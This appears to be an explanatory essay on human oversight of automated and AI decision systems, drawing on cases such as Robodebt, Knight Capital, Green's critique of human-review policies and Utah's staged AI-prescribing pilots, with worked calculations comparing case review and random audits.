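*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop around whatever task the AI performs. The overseer monitors the system, assesses any risk against the goals of oversight, decides whether to act, and intervenes if needed. The intervention changes how the system behaves, and the overseer then monitors the result.

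Human oversight of an AI is a control loop with the same parts as a thermostat's. The AI and its task are the plant, logs and reports are the sensors, the overseer is the controller, and the override or stop button is the actuator. Oversight can therefore fail in the same ways as any other loop. A manager who learns about mistakes only from appeals has a poor sensor. A manager who gets accurate figures three months late may correct a problem that has since changed. An ombudsman who can only recommend a new law has no actuator.

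Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight often needs at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual results before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, people study many results together and can retrain the system, redesign it or change how staff work with it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. Suppose a hospital uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist might correct one report, a safety officer might notice over several weeks that the AI misses bleeding in certain patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining.

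An overseer who can't deal with a risk can pass it to another layer of oversight. This failed in Robodebt, where tribunal rulings in individual cases never led the agency to change the scheme.

Monitoring works only if overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if they are able and willing to act and a useful action is available. These conditions build on those of Sterz and colleagues but split knowledge into separate steps, which helps to locate a failure. At Knight Capital, for example, staff had the warning emails but didn't notice them, while the technicians noticed the problem but misinterpreted its cause.

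The framework also describes three levels of ambition for human involvement: people may be there only to take over when the AI fails, to catch its errors as well, or to work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An organisation should be wary of promising the third, since the pooled experiments showed no such gain on average.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this showed that two overseers might each leave problems to the other. The researchers didn't test whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm, and an agency with 20 reviewers would still have to decide how to divide them between the layers. The researchers also concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which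 may need limits built in before release.

### Before a decision takes effect

People probably do the most good per hour when they choose the system's goal and decide whether to automate at all, because a fault they remove at this stage never reaches anyone. If Australian officials had acted on their lawyers' early advice, a few people could have prevented all of Robodebt's false debts. But people at this stage will miss problems nobody has foreseen, such as honest claimants repaying money they don't owe. They also know nothing about any particular claimant. And they may want the savings too much to examine the rule closely, so someone with no stake in them should be able to reject the system.

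Checking inputs means comparing the records with the facts they describe. In the invented benefits agency, an officer who telephones an employer might discover that the software has merged two people with the same name. This check won't show when the system misuses accurate data, as Robodebt did with annual incomes. Checking every record is a lot of work, but software can find duplicates and impossible dates and leave people to resolve them. Checking a whole data feed whenever its supplier changes it takes even less work, and one feed may affect thousands of claims.

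Approval before action lets a person prevent harm in a single case after the software has reached its conclusion. However, approvers see only the actions the software proposes, one at a time. Forty officers could each approve ten results of the same faulty rule without anyone recognising a pattern. Approvers will also miss many of the errors if errors are rare. Approval usually takes more staff time and causes more delay than any other form of oversight.

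An agency can reduce officers' workload by requiring their approval only when the software proposes to refuse a claim or cut a payment. The software could grant claims by itself. Most claimants would then get a quick answer, and officers would have more time to review refusals and cuts. However, a mistaken grant can leave the claimant with a debt if the agency discovers the error a year later.

### Once decisions take effect

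A person who watches the system with a stop control can catch sudden changes, such as a doubling of payment cuts in one morning, but will probably miss a fault that does the same harm every day. This arrangement needs few staff because one person can watch a large system, but attention fades and false alarms interrupt good decisions.

Watching works only if harm builds up more slowly than people react. If it takes five minutes to notice a problem and press the stop button, a system that makes 10,000 decisions in a 7.5-hour day would make about 110 more before it stopped. Knight's router, at its average pace, would have made about 440,000 more trades. At that speed, an automatic circuit breaker has to stop the system first.

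Appeals bring in facts that only the affected person has, but they reveal little about people who don't appeal, as Michigan's review showed. They look cheap to an agency because claimants do much of the work, often while short of money. Appeals would be more useful if the agency postponed a cut until it had heard the appeal, and sent every successful appeal to someone with the power to change the rule behind the original decision.

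Auditors who examine a random sample of results can see the cases the software passed over, differences between groups, and slow changes over time, all of which approvers and appeal officers miss. But they find problems only after some harm has happened, and their samples will rarely include uncommon errors. They can also apply the wrong standard, as Australia's employment department did when it tested its compliance software against outdated rules. And an audit achieves nothing unless somebody has the power to change or retire the system.

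Organisations have a reason to limit their monitoring. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence of what a firm knew, whereas a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. The EU's AI Act could strengthen this incentive, because organisations will have to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it may pose a risk, and a firm that finds no problem can keep its system running. Regulators can counter this by requiring random audits and punishing a missing audit more heavily than an honest report of errors.

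### Whether reviewers make bad tools look safe

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments rely far too much on people who review individual cases. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

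Green first argues that evidence doesn't support these policies. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. A right to human review after a decision is also weak, because it puts the burden on the people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it.

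The second complaint is that a reviewer's presence makes a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to use it. If it does, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

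A reviewer can also shift blame away from the people who chose the tool. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes improving a tool that needs frequent overrides or no longer using it.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first, an agency would write a report justifying the algorithm. The report would have to show that the use crosses no red line, such as violating fundamental rights, and assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions alone if they needed little discretion. People alone would decide if the algorithm were untrustworthy and the decision needed a lot of discretion. In mixed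 cases, people would decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research showed a benefit.

The report would also need evidence that people can oversee this particular algorithm. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor it after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. The model for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

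Australia's aged-care tool would have had trouble passing the first stage of Green's scheme, because the decision needs a lot of discretion and nobody had tested the algorithm against independent clinicians' judgement. The scheme would have kept people making the decision until somebody had run that test.

Some objections come from the paper itself. Green accepts that better design could help reviewers, and that the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors. But Green thinks even perfect reviewers could do harm by making an unjust system harder to oppose. That is a good reason not to perfect a tool that nobody should use, but it has less force in a benefits office with a legitimate purpose, where every error an officer catches helps someone.

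Under the scheme, algorithms must also meet a higher standard than the people they would replace. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping the status quo, but in mixed cases the default is still human decision-making. Miami's asylum judges would very likely have failed a test of consistency. It would be fairer to test the algorithm, the staff and the two together on the same cases.

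Public approval can be slow, and it can let harmful systems through. For American federal agencies, Green suggests notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and responds to the public's comments. This process can take years, as Caputo's example of the limit on fine particles shows, so a model retrained every month would need approval for a range of changes, not for each version. Elected bodies can also want a harmful system, as an elected government wanted the savings from Robodebt.

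Green's criticism applies only to approvals and overrides, because the paper defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. Green's alternative also relies on people, but it places them where they can reject the whole system.

### Criteria for placing people

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the form of oversight to the level of risk. People would have the final say over the most sensitive systems, take part in medium- and high-risk decisions, and only monitor low-risk ones. Risk is a sensible starting point, but it measures only how much a mistake would matter. A person may still be unable to find the mistake, as happened with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions while reviewing a high-risk decision.

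The record of failures and experiments suggests six criteria:

- *Reversibility.* If nobody can undo the harm, a person should check before the action. If a refund or a second appointment puts things right, a later check may be enough.
- *Time before harm.* People need minutes or days to understand a problem. If harm comes sooner, the software needs a fixed limit or an automatic hold, and people should deal with what it holds.
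- *Detectability.* A reviewer needs something to compare the result with, such as payslips or a conversation with the claimant. Without it, approval adds delay and little else.
- *Volume.* The number of cases, divided by the staff hours available, determines how long each review can last.
- *Need for discretion.* If the right answer depends on circumstances that no form can list, someone who knows those circumstances must be able to change the result.
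- *Shared errors.* Case-by-case review suits mistakes with separate causes. If one faulty rule produces many mistakes, people should look for it before launch and in random audits.

Different organisations can also make the same errors. Reed and colleagues warn that agents at different firms may behave alike, without any agreement between the firms, if their developers used overlapping training data and similar models. Each firm's auditors might then see only a small oddity, while a regulator who compared the firms could see the pattern.

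Applied to tasks from earlier cases, the criteria lead to different answers:

| Task | What matters most | Where people do most good |
|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Mistakes are easy to reverse, and the claimant notices them | Reading complaints and monthly figures |
| Stopping a suspicious bank transfer | The money can disappear within minutes | Calling the customer after software has held the payment |
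| Cutting a benefit | A missed rent payment can lead to eviction, and an officer can check payslips | Approving each cut, with random audits of the rest |
| Assessing an older person's care needs | No form covers every circumstance | Interviewing the person, with the power to change the result |
| Calculating debts from annual income | One bad rule affects every case | Legal and technical review before launch |

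The criteria sometimes conflict, as when a decision is irreversible, and so needs approval, but is made too often for anyone to approve properly. The agency can then change the task instead of the staffing, for example by delaying each cut by 28 days so that auditors have time to examine a sample and cancel the whole batch if they find a fault. If the agency can't delay or limit an irreversible action, and reviewers can't recognise a mistake, it has a strong reason not to automate the decision.

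### What the same hours can find

An illustrative calculation shows how much placement matters. Suppose the agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 3,000 are wrong. It has 1,667 hours for review, roughly the work of 22 officers for ten days. The officers could spend one minute on every case, or ten minutes on each of the 10,000 cases with the highest risk scores. The catch rates and the share of errors among the riskiest cases are assumptions.

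| | One minute on every case | Ten minutes on the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| Errors among the cases reviewed | 3,000 | 1,800 (60% of all errors) |
| Share of those errors caught | 20% | 80% |
| Errors found | 600 | 1,440 |
| Errors left | 2,400 | 1,560 |

Officers who concentrate on the riskiest cases find more than twice as many errors in the same time, but this depends on a good ranking. If the riskiest tenth held only a tenth of the errors, officers would find just 240. The two methods find the same number of errors when the riskiest tenth holds 25% of them, because officers would then find 80% of 750, or 600. The agency also needs a score for the risk that the decision is *wrong*, which isn't the same as the risk that the claimant is committing fraud.

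Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. If reviewers who spend one minute on each case wrongly reverse 1% of the 97,000 correct decisions, they create 970 new errors, more than the 600 they repair. With ten minutes per case, reviewers could wrongly reverse 5% of the 8,200 correct decisions they see, or 410, and still leave the agency with 1,030 fewer errors. An agency that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would not see that the one-minute reviews increase the total.

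Even with a good ranking, 1,200 errors remain among the 90,000 cases that nobody opens. A random audit of all decisions can reveal them. If auditors examine 200 cases thoroughly enough to recognise any error, the chance that they meet at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ = 99.8%.

The auditors would expect to find about six errors in 200 cases. That is far fewer than 1,440, and it gives only a rough measure, since six errors would be consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 6%. The audit is valuable because it can show what the errors have in common. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 errors come from a single bad rule that the risk score treats as safe. The auditors would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. If they recognise the cause and managers fix the rule, the next 100,000 decisions will contain 1,000 fewer errors without any extra review.

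The agency can do both audits and reviews. At half an hour each, 200 audits take 100 hours, the same time as 600 ten-minute reviews. If officers skipped those reviews, they would miss about 86 errors they would otherwise have caught, or fewer if they skipped the lowest-ranked cases. For most agencies, the audits would be worth that loss.

### Utah's staged release

An organisation can also move people to a different point in the loop as it learns how well a system works. Utah is trying this in a pilot, ending in October 2027, with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatment to adults without an office visit. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews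 them every day. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

The task suits this arrangement. The AI can only choose among treatment pathways approved in advance, much as a furnace controller can only move its valve within limits. The pilot covers creams and other topical treatments, not pills, and excludes severe acne. Most mistakes should be easier to reverse than a wrongly cancelled benefit, and patients can see whether their skin improves.

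But the early stages are too small to reveal rare harm. An error that affected 3% of patients would almost certainly appear among the first 100, but one that affected one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of not appearing, and would probably not appear in the second stage either. The weekly samples also include only prescriptions that the AI has issued, so they would miss any patient it wrongly turned away. One of the overseeing physicians, Zaid Fadul, is the company's chief medical adviser, which may make it harder for him to recommend stopping.

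ASCO AI in Oncology defines Nolla's stages by the number of patients and mentions no score that the AI must reach to advance. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes a related pilot that does require such scores, run by Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows four disagreements at most. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree in more than 99%. Once the AI has met both thresholds, physicians review only monthly random samples. The company must also report complaints and harm to patients every month.

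The second pass mark is much harder to meet by luck than the first. If the true rate of physician disagreement with the AI's decisions were 3%, the AI would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That might not meet Legion's standard, although a first prescription leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than a renewal does. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because physicians who see the AI's answer first may agree too readily.

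In a Utah pilot, a third company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers the pilot's safeguards meaningful, according to a summary of her commentary in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. One of these safeguards is that physicians review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients as it makes them, and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

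In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule for an AI product only for a limited, supervised period and only together with the agency that regulates the industry. This gives a second body a say in whether to automate, but it doesn't guarantee the public review before launch that Green wants.

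Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's app might be a medical device that needs federal review.

### When there are too few staff

Utah's stages assume that physicians are available to review the first few hundred patients. Some American agencies say they no longer have people to spare. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was untenable after cuts to staff and contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said AI agents would have to do the work and report back.

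Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person in the loop only in an agency with a strong risk-management framework, a well-analysed network and continuous monitoring. In effect, this moves people from approving to setting limits and watching.

These safeguards come from computer security, Rojas's field, and they fit security hazards. They restrict what an agent can reach and help staff notice its unusual network activity. They wouldn't reveal that an agent had refused a farm loan it should have granted, because a wrong refusal can look normal in network monitoring. For such decisions, the department would still need people who understand loans.

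Officials from other agencies at the same event emphasized different points. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever does either remains responsible for the consequences. That responsibility is a reason for oversight, but it doesn't provide the staff to carry it out. Joe Croghan said the National Institutes of Health is building the means to apply policies and data rules to its AI tools now, before it has many more of them. Bill Watkins said staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration use only specific models and monitor them continuously.

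The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which tools to use and how not to use them. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said that governance has to be active, but that her team often gets more AI experiment proposals than it can support. So even oversight from outside individual cases can have too few people.

Most of these measures place people where one decision affects many cases, as in choosing the model, writing the policy or training the users. That is a reasonable response to a shortage, but it leaves the results unchecked unless somebody also examines finished cases. Suppose cuts left the invented agency with a tenth of its review time, or 167 hours. Its staff could still audit 200 random decisions for half an hour each and spend ten minutes on each of the 400 riskiest. They would catch only a small fraction of the 3,000 errors, but would very probably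 notice a fault that affected 3% of cases.

Finding the fault would take just 100 of those hours. Repairing it takes someone who understands the rule and has the authority to suspend it, and staff cuts may remove that person too. If the agency can't keep at least those 100 hours and that person, it should automate fewer decisions, and the first it leaves to staff should be those it can't undo.
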